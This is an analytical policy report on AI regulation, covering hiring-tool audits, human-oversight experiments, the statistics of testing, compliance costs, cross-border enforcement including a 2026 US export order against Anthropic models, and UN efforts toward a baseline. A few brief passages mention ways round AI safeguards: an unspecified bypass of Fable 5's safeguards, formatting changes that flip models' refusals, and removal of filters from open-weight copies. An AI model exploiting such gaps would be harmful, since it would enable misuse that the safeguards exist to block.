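In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later analysed all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In this larger set, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. Missing data was the bigger problem, since 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53.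 If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

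Some other audits revealed even less because they used randomly generated applicant scores, which can't show how a tool treats real people. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit with little or no data about its own applicants.

### Complaints that didn't reach the regulator

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The state auditors also called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the responsible agency.

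Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so could gain from stricter enforcement. The city agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complain, or to create a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

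Even if every AI system had a complaint route, the number of complaints would be hard to interpret. A low number might mean that the tools work well, that applicants don't know about them, or that the hotline sends callers to the wrong office. Incident reports are just as hard to interpret. A new reporting duty could increase the number of recorded incidents even while harm was falling, so governments need a separate measure of harm to judge whether the duty works.

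New York may soon provide a fairer test of its law. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The results up to mid-2025 come from a period when employers decided whether the law covered them and the regulator mostly waited for complaints, so they don't show that a compulsory audit with a pass mark would fail. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator and that the regulator publish them in one place, which would at least save people from searching company websites for them.

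### Whether people catch the AI's mistakes

Most rules for high-risk uses also require human oversight, on the theory that a person, such as a recruiter, will notice when the software gets something wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control how biased they were.

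Without AI, participants chose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was less extreme, at levels the researchers based on the behaviour of real language models, participants' choices showed almost the same bias. In some conditions, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices towards them.

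The qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie in any single case. The discrimination became visible only over many decisions. A real recruiter who reviews one shortlist at a time would also have difficulty noticing it.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already done an arithmetic task or played a game that measured trustworthiness, and participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account,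 and a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two AIs equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women. The generic AI favoured men, and the people it advised discriminated against women. Among those the fair AI advised, the gender gap disappeared but bias by nationality remained. Participants didn't trust either AI very much. Even when an AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice.

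Research by the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre found that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it, according to a summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025). This raises doubts about the AI Act's reliance on human oversight as one of its main safeguards.

The two experiments found different levels of deference to AI, and the choice of participants may explain much of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The studies that gave experts a realistic task found either much weaker evidence or none. The 90% figure is therefore probably too high for experienced recruiters. But the professionals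 in Italy and Germany still discriminated even though they were sceptical of the AI, so scepticism isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

How an employer organises the review may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made their own identification before they saw the AI's advice, then switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. The task was too different from hiring for a direct comparison, but asking recruiters to commit to an answer first would cost employers little and is worth trying.

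These results suggest a more specific duty than "a person must oversee the system". The recruiter in country C opens only the top ten files, so she can't notice that the tool wrongly ranked someone 240th. An employer could ask her to score a random sample of low-ranked candidates before she sees their ranking. It could also plant 50 known mistakes in the tool's output over a year and count how many she corrects. If she corrected ten, she would be catching about 20% of mistakes of that kind, and a regulator could ask for a better result.

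### What a test can prove

Testing before release doesn't depend on a busy recruiter, but it has mathematical limits. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the provider runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. The earlier estimate for the general chatbot used this rule. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the provider needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

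| Failure rate the provider wants to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Tests can reveal common failures cheaply, but they are poor at ruling out rare ones. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives the example of driverless cars, which had unacceptable accidents even after companies had logged more than a million miles of evaluation. If each mile is counted as a trial, a million miles without a serious accident would only have shown that the rate was below about three per million miles.

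Bias is harder to test for because the tester must compare two rates. In the earlier example, the tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The gap is 10 percentage points, but the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is about 7 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 400 men and 400 women, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence of a real difference. A small employer's annual audit may include too few applicants to distinguish bias from chance.

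The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a provider makes 30,000 CVs by changing the names on 200 templates, it has far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. Small changes in formatting can also matter. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after such changes. And when the provider updates the tool, the old trials are evidence about a version no longer in use.

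### Certifying AI against a number

Even with a perfect measurement of a failure rate, a regulator wouldn't know whether the rate was acceptable. Levy and Perl point out that no major AI law or framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They contrast this with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

One proposal is a two-stage certificate. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. A tester, who doesn't need to see inside the model, then makes many slightly altered versions of each input, such as a photo with added glare, and records how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the system would choose that wrong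 answer. Repeating this for a random sample of inputs gives an upper bound on the whole system's failure probability. The system passes if this bound is below the authority's limit.

Separating the stages is a good idea because it makes politicians or regulators say openly how much risk they will accept. The measurement is less convincing for very rare failures. When researchers checked the method against exact calculations on small neural networks, it was off by less than 1%. That is impressive for a failure limit of 10% but much too coarse for one in a billion, the limit the proposal uses in its emergency braking example. By the proposal's statistical formula, a bound that tight at 99% confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ sampled images, compared with about 23,000 for a margin of one percentage point.

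Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and haven't certified a real product. They also say their method doesn't cover fairness, deliberate attacks or conditions outside the certified range. For the hiring tool, the method might show that a spelling mistake rarely changes a candidate's rating from suitable to unsuitable, but not that the tool treats men and women equally.

Regulators could set numerical limits for fairness. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that a consistent 20% gap between groups' scores could trigger an investigation of a system that evaluates people for jobs, and that the limit should be much lower for systems that affect access to medical care. The European Commission has already specified how many experiments to run on medical tests for diseases such as HIV, and what results are good enough. But the EU's standards bodies were reluctant to choose a limit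 for fundamental rights because they thought they lacked the expertise and authority.

### What the duties cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would cost a provider €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission expected deployers to spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

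These forecasts came from the Commission, which wanted the law, and lawmakers later changed the text. A supporting study, which the Commission paid outside consultants to write, included a much larger cost. It estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Companies that already have such a system, as many medical device makers do, would avoid most of this cost. Because the high-risk duties don't apply yet, a survey today could measure only what companies spend on preparing.

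Fixed costs like these are hardest on small firms. A company that pays €200,000 for a quality system and sells 20 high-risk products spends €10,000 per product, while a start-up with one product must recover the full €200,000 from it. Pouget and Zuhdi say the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, had a similar effect, because unclear rules and the resulting costs disproportionately hurt small and medium-sized companies. A numerical pass mark could help, because a small firm would know when it had done enough.

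Some safeguards also make the product less accurate. In the Commission researchers' experiment, removing gender and nationality from the hiring model cut its accuracy from 91% to 85%. An employer might see that as a drawback, although the 6 points came partly from information that employers are usually not allowed to consider.

For poorer countries, enforcement may be a bigger obstacle than compliance. New York is one of the richest cities in the world, yet its agency cited a lack of resources to explain why it relied on complaints to enforce a single law on hiring software. A country with few regulators would need to check hospitals and banks as well as employers. It would also need tests in its own languages, and a foreign provider has little reason to pay for these if the market is small.

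### High-risk and moderate-risk duties

For high-risk uses, the evidence favours fixing the tool before anyone uses it. The clearest improvement in these studies came from the fair AI, which removed the gender gap in people's final choices without requiring them to notice anything. Testing tools against a pass mark fits this approach, and hiring discrimination is common enough for a reasonably sized test to detect. Human oversight is worth including only if employers measure how many mistakes it catches. Published audits are weak evidence when employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit. None of these studies measured a fall in harm after a legal duty took effect, so the case for high-risk duties still rests partly on reasoning about what should work.

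The experiments and the New York law involved hiring, lending and military judgements, so they provide very little evidence about moderate-risk uses. The best argument for light duties there comes from the mathematics of testing. If a shop's chatbot misstates the refund policy 1% of the time, a test of 300 varied questions has about a 95% chance of exposing the problem, and the shop can run it in an afternoon. Human oversight is a much worse fit, because nobody will review each answer before the customer sees it.

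A randomised trial could settle much of this. A government about to introduce the duties could randomly choose which employers had to comply in the first year and which in the second. Researchers would send all of them matched applications from fictitious men and women, then compare the gender gap in interview offers across the two groups of employers. If about 30% of applicants got an interview, detecting a 5-percentage-point reduction in the gap would take roughly 10,500 applications, and more if employers differed widely. Employers and their suppliers would record their hours and invoices so that researchers could also calculate the cost of each percentage point of improvement.

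The government could run a parallel trial on moderate-risk uses. It would require a random half of chatbot suppliers to test their products, and have mystery shoppers ask the chatbots about refunds. If the duties narrowed the gap in hiring but left refund errors unchanged, the government would have good reason to keep the duties for high-risk uses and drop them for moderate-risk uses.

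## Can rules reach systems built or run abroad?

A duty that works still helps only the people it reaches. The candidate ranked 240th applied for a job in country C, but the company that could fix the ranking is in country A and its software runs in country B. Governments have five main ways to deal with a company in that position:

- *Market law.* C sets conditions for any tool that companies sell or use there.
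- *Home law.* A regulates the companies that develop AI on its territory.
- *Export controls.* A requires a licence before its companies supply sensitive technology to foreigners.
- *Mutual recognition.* C accepts A's tests or certificates as its own.
- *Certification of countries.* An international body checks whether A regulates AI properly, and other countries restrict trade with A if it fails.

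Each of these can reach some foreign systems, but none of them makes a safeguard apply wherever a company develops or deploys AI.

### Selling into a regulated market

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, in the text that AGORA archives, covers deployers located in the EU and any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Article 2 doesn't mention servers, so the company in A can't escape the Act by hosting its tool in B.

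The result for the hiring tool depends on who sells it, who uses it and where the job is:

| Provider | Employer | The job | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | In the EU | In the EU | Yes, to both companies |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | At the employer's Paris office | Probably to both, because the ranking is used in the EU |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | In Toronto, though the applicant lives in Madrid | Probably not |
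| In the EU, selling only abroad | Outside the EU | Outside the EU | Generally not |

The last row matters most for an international baseline. A company in Lisbon could sell a biased ranking tool to employers in C without meeting the EU's high-risk duties, because the Act regulates what companies sell or use in the EU, not everything they make there. The Act would not protect applicants in C, even if C had no AI law of its own.

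Rules are harder to enforce abroad. The EU AI Act requires a foreign provider of a high-risk system to appoint a representative in the EU, so regulators have someone to contact. If the provider ignores them, regulators can stop EU employers from using the system, but they can't easily search the provider's offices abroad.

Market law can also impose costs on countries that get little of the protection. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) says that Guatemalan companies exporting AI to the EU must meet the Act's requirements, and that the country may have to invest heavily in technology, staff and new rules. The paper warns that this could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. For example, a Guatemalan provider might pay for tests that protect applicants in Spain, but applicants in Guatemala would have no right to see the results.

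### Regulating developers at home

Officials in country A, where the provider is based, are in the best position to inspect it. They can visit its offices, demand its training data and fine it in a local court. They could also require the provider to test the tool for foreign buyers before exporting it.

But A's government has little reason to pay for this, since the applicants in C don't vote in A. It may see weak rules as an advantage. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn of a race to the bottom in which states relax their rules to help their own companies compete. A strict law in A would also not apply to a developer in country D that sells a similar tool to the employer in C.

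### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Export controls are a stronger form of home-state power. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

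David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic also said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details.

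The department later let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press). On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

It is unclear whether the order was lawful. Users of a hosted model receive its answers but never the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that US regulators have usually understood an export as a transfer of the technology, such as its source code, and have treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. It adds that the order cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied to every foreign national. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can use a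 model's answers to train a rival model, a process called distillation. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that the House of Representatives had felt the need to pass a bill in January extending export controls to remote access. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order.

Whether or not the order was lawful, it shows how much power a home state has over a hosted model. A letter to one company took effect worldwide within hours, without a treaty or any foreign government's consent. The EU could have kept the models out of Europe, but it couldn't have shut them off in other countries, such as Brazil.

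The United States used this power for its own national security and set no public standard that other countries could use to predict the next order. If the hiring tool had run on Fable 5, the employer in C would have lost it overnight. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may need controls on any internal tool that sends data to a restricted model. But the order would not have made the tool's ranking fairer, and a biased tool built on an unrestricted model would have kept running.

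The episode may also make foreign customers less willing to depend on American AI. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility in US policy undercuts global safety and governance.

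The US government has since kept considerable influence over releases. An executive order of 2 June had promised a voluntary framework for frontier models and said it did not create mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic turned the voluntary framework into licensing in practice. Two weeks after that action, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch.

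Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published the framework by October, so it was unclear whether companies could still share their models with foreign governments. If companies can't, a strong home state could prevent other countries from testing a model before release.

### Relying on another country's certificate

Under mutual recognition, a country accepts inspections done by a foreign company's home country, so it needs no power over the company itself. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) runs a system of this kind. According to Trager and colleagues, its testing bodies review one another's work, and participating jurisdictions may not repeat the tests.

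The countries would also need to agree on what a certificate for the hiring tool covers, which raises Ferrario's question of when two systems count as the same. A certificate for the English version that A's inspectors examined might not cover the Spanish version that C's employer uses. The employer could also change the tool's settings after the inspection.

Recognition adds no protection if C doesn't require a certificate. It also doesn't cover a provider in D if D has no agreement with C. In Geneva, the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, suggested a smaller step that could build trust between regulators. They could link their regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, to run joint tests and share evidence (United Nations).

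### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose a more forceful system. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards and set up an International AI Organization.
2. The organisation audits each country's regulation of AI and certifies the countries that meet the standards. It doesn't certify companies or their products.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified country went into making them.
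4. They may also refuse to sell uncertified countries the specialised chips that AI developers need.

A country could lose its certificate if it failed to enforce the bans. This rule is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, where each government would like the others to bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own access to certified markets.

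If A had no certificate, C's employer couldn't buy the hiring tool. The ban could also apply to a car that engineers had designed with A's AI, but a customs officer can't tell which model helped design it. Timber certifiers deal with a similar problem by keeping records at every stage from the forest to the shop. Countries would need comparable records for AI, but a manufacturer could leave a model out of them.

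Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure changes what governments do. Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, which evaluates countries' rules against money laundering. By their figures, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, compared with 36% in 2012. The increase is evidence that countries adopted better rules, but not that criminals laundered less money.

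The proposal focuses on frontier models, though Trager and colleagues say countries could extend it to other harms, such as biased algorithms, once they agreed on standards. A small group of countries could start without waiting for everyone. But a group that included neither the United States nor China would have to give up most leading models or exempt them from the ban.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would use chip controls to cut off states outside the agreement from the most advanced AI chips. This could make it harder to train a frontier model in those states, but it wouldn't affect a simple formula for scoring CVs, which can run on an ordinary laptop.

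### Models that anyone can download

Several of these routes depend on a developer or supplier that can change or withdraw a system. Nobody can do that for every copy of an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and anyone can download and run them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) writes that developers lose control once the weights are public, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

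Suppose C's employer downloads such a model, runs it on its own computers and uses it to rank the 400 applications. The model's developer can't switch it off, and there is no sale for A to block. But C can still regulate the employer, which has an office and a bank account and is known to the applicants. Under a law like the EU's, the employer might also take on the provider's duties. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk uses.

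Open weights therefore weaken rules about models more than rules about uses. A hospital or bank must follow C's law whichever model it runs. A developer's filter against hacking is much less useful once criminals have their own copy of the model and can remove it. This is a reason to include high-risk uses in a baseline, even if countries also want capability thresholds.

The problem is growing. On OpenRouter, a platform that sends users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch models, so the figure is weak evidence of AI use in general. Control is part of the models' appeal. Countries like Malaysia describe them as "something you can control", according to another Lawfare article.

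The June order may have strengthened that appeal. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that 18 days without the two Anthropic models helped Chinese open-weight developers. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that two Chinese companies released new open models around the week of the ban, but accepts that the releases don't prove the companies had caught up with Mythos.

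The US government's risk review leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press attributes this partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Open models benefit small companies, which can adapt them cheaply, and researchers, who can examine them. But excluding them leaves a large gap in a system meant to deal with dangerous capabilities.

### Trade law and trade threats

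Countries that restrict foreign AI also have to consider trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets members regulate products for reasons such as health and safety, as long as they don't discriminate against foreign products or restrict trade more than necessary. A bias test that both local and foreign products must pass would fairly easily meet these conditions. A rule that accepted tests only from local laboratories would be harder to defend, because members are supposed to accept foreign test results where they can.

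The agreement covers only goods, so the online hiring tool is more likely to fall under the WTO's agreement on services. A country's duties there depend heavily on which services it has promised to open to foreigners. Certifying countries would face the greatest legal difficulty under either agreement, because it would ban a product based on where its AI came from, even if the product was as safe as one already on sale. Governments would have to rely on exceptions, such as those for protecting life or national security.

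Threats from a large trading partner may deter governments more than a WTO case would. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory.

The Canadian case involved a tax, so it doesn't prove that a country would abandon a safety rule under the same pressure. But a small country with a strict AI law would have more to lose from such threats than the EU would. A common baseline has a practical advantage over separate national laws, because a larger power would find it harder to threaten countries one at a time if a dozen of them adopted the same rule at once.

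### Do strict rules spread or drive products away?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. This can happen when a company follows EU rules everywhere to keep its European customers without maintaining several versions of its product, or when other governments copy EU law. *Between Innovation and Oversight* reports that some researchers expect the AI Act to become a global standard because the EU market is so large.

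*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that a theory about how rules spread has become a claim that Europe should set them. This matters for international minimum safeguards because a company in Guatemala may follow EU rules to keep its customers without thinking the rules are good.

Gill predicted the opposite in Geneva, warning that fragmented rules encourage "regulatory arbitrage", in which developers and vendors move their activities to places with weaker oversight. A related worry is that companies will keep their headquarters where they are but withhold products from strict markets.

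These predictions partly concern different kinds of law. Moving an office out of the EU might help a company avoid a home law, which applies to companies based there. The AI Act is a market law, so it still applies as long as the company sells in Europe.

Some invented figures show when each outcome is likely. Suppose meeting EU rules costs the company in A $300,000 a year. If its European sales would otherwise earn $200,000, it will leave Europe. If they would earn $1 million, it will stay and decide what to sell elsewhere. Keeping a second, less regulated version might cost $100,000 a year. If selling the EU version everywhere would cost less than that in extra work and lost sales, the company will sell only that version. Otherwise, it will sell both.

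The Brussels effect may spread some safeguards but not others. If the company retrains its model to stop marking down parents, it would have to do extra work to sell the biased version in C. But it can easily switch off explanations and complaint handling outside the EU, and doing so saves money. Applicants in C could therefore get a fairer ranking but no way to challenge it.

### The evidence so far

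The best evidence for the Brussels effect comes from privacy law. Trager and colleagues say that the GDPR influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries, and that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted EU privacy policy to keep access to the European market.

The AI Act has had less visible influence than the GDPR. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that language model providers still used the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. The study cites a legal commentary that calls the expected spread of the Act a "Brussels Mirage". But privacy policies are a poor place to look for bias tests or human oversight, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect.

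Governments such as South Korea's and Vietnam's have copied the EU's categories more readily than its duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also finds wide differences in how jurisdictions govern general-purpose AI. Some reporting duties specify the recipient, trigger, deadline and consequences of not reporting, while others don't. Some jurisdictions ban practices that others allow under conditions, so an agreement written for one approach may not fit easily into the law of a jurisdiction that takes the other.

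Companies have also withheld products from the EU. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, months after their American launch. That September, Apple launched live translation for its AirPods everywhere but the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. Two months later it announced a European release. Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, do not allow people who live in the EU or companies based there to use the models directly, though Europeans may use products that contain them.

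These cases show that a large market may get a product later than other markets or on different terms. They aren't evidence that the AI Act's high-risk duties drive products away, since those duties weren't in force. Apple's European launches also suggest that companies sometimes withhold a product only temporarily.

The evidence of relocation is weaker still. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes open letters in which industry executives warned that EU rules could lead companies to move abroad, but it doesn't count any moves. Executives who want lighter rules have a reason to give such warnings, and a company may also move for tax, investment or staff.

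So far, delayed products and different versions for different markets look more likely than a worldwide EU standard or a mass departure from Europe. This is tentative because most of the evidence comes from privacy and competition law.

### How to find out which prediction is right

The EU's high-risk duties for hiring tools begin on 2 December 2027, which will allow a much better test. Before then, researchers could choose 100 tools whose makers sell both in the EU and in a country with no similar law, and another 100 whose makers sell in that country but not in the EU. They would send the same CVs through all 200 tools in that country, record the impact ratios for women, and check whether rejected applicants could get an explanation or complain. They would repeat the test two years after the duties began.

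Suppose the average impact ratio in C rose from 0.75 to 0.85 among companies that also sell in the EU, and from 0.75 to 0.80 among the others. The extra improvement of 0.05 would be evidence of a Brussels effect, provided the two groups had been improving at similar rates beforehand. If explanations and complaint routes stayed rare in C, people there would have gained a better product but not the rights that go with it.

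Researchers would also need to count the companies that left the EU, launched there later or moved their engineers abroad. They should include companies that had disappeared by the second round, or they would miss the strongest evidence for Gill's prediction. If few companies left but the tools improved only in the EU, both predictions would be wrong. Applicants in C would then need their own law, and a baseline would be one way to get it.

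## Who could agree a baseline and check that it is kept?

A baseline would protect applicants in country C only if someone wrote it and someone noticed when a government ignored it. Governments could write one at the UN, in a smaller group of willing states, through technical standards organisations, or through regulators who already oversee a particular industry.

### What each possible author lacks

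A UN treaty could include every country, which would address Pakistan's complaint about rules written by a few countries. But treaties bind only the states that join them, and the US government has rejected global rules on AI several times since 2025. Each additional government also makes it harder to agree on details such as which tests a provider must run.

A smaller group can leave out reluctant governments, but its members may still be slow to commit. Two years after the Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature, one of the 21 signatories had ratified it. A group without the United States and China would also have little influence over the companies that train most leading models. It would have more influence over hiring tools, because its members could regulate the employers that use them.

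ISO and the IEC have the technical expertise. At ISO, each country's standards body has one vote, and a new standard needs two-thirds of the participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Private certifiers then audit companies against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. They can withdraw a certificate, but they can't stop a company from selling a tool without one, and the company they audit usually pays them. Standards bodies are better placed to say how to measure the gap between men's and women's scores than to decide how large a gap is acceptable, which is a political choice.

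Sector regulators already have inspectors and the power to take products off the market. Medical regulators agreed on a ranking for software partly because they all did the same job. Hiring has no equivalent regulator. The closest body is the International Labour Organization, which writes labour conventions but can't order anyone to withdraw a tool that ranks applicants.

### What the UN Dialogue produced

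The UN Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In its press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the Dialogue's purpose as exchanging best practices, sharing experience and building common approaches, which falls far short of negotiating a treaty.

CADE counts more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. The country counts may differ because people can attend from a country that sent no official delegation, and two other large digital events in Geneva that week might have raised the headcount. Even on the lower figure, about 84% of the UN's 193 members sent a delegation.

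The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, afterwards published a summary of their own observations, which therefore does not commit any government. The UN Innovation Network lists the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence": weighing AI's benefits against its risks while building countries' capacity, closing the gaps in computing power and skills, protecting human rights and children throughout the life of AI systems, and cooperating internationally.

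None of the four contains a minimum safeguard, a risk tier, an inspection or a consequence for a government that does nothing. The co-chairs want "inclusive and interoperable approaches", which suits advocates of compatible national rules better than supporters of a baseline. According to ITU, more than 500 of the roughly 1,500 written submissions to the Dialogue asked for the process to continue after July.

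### Singapore's idea and the Bridgetown deadline

In September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that countries should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). His wording was more tentative than that headline. He thought it was too late to halt AI development, and asked instead for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an institution that would do for AI some of what the ITU does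 for telecommunications and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common legal framework at the same meeting.

A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and leaves the detailed duties for later agreements. The best-known example is the UN's climate convention. Governments began negotiating it in February 1991 and adopted it in May 1992, but the first binding limits on emissions, set by the Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Countries negotiating an AI convention could likewise agree quickly that they should manage the risks of hiring tools, then take years to produce any rule on how to test them.

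At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and to back it with independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses.

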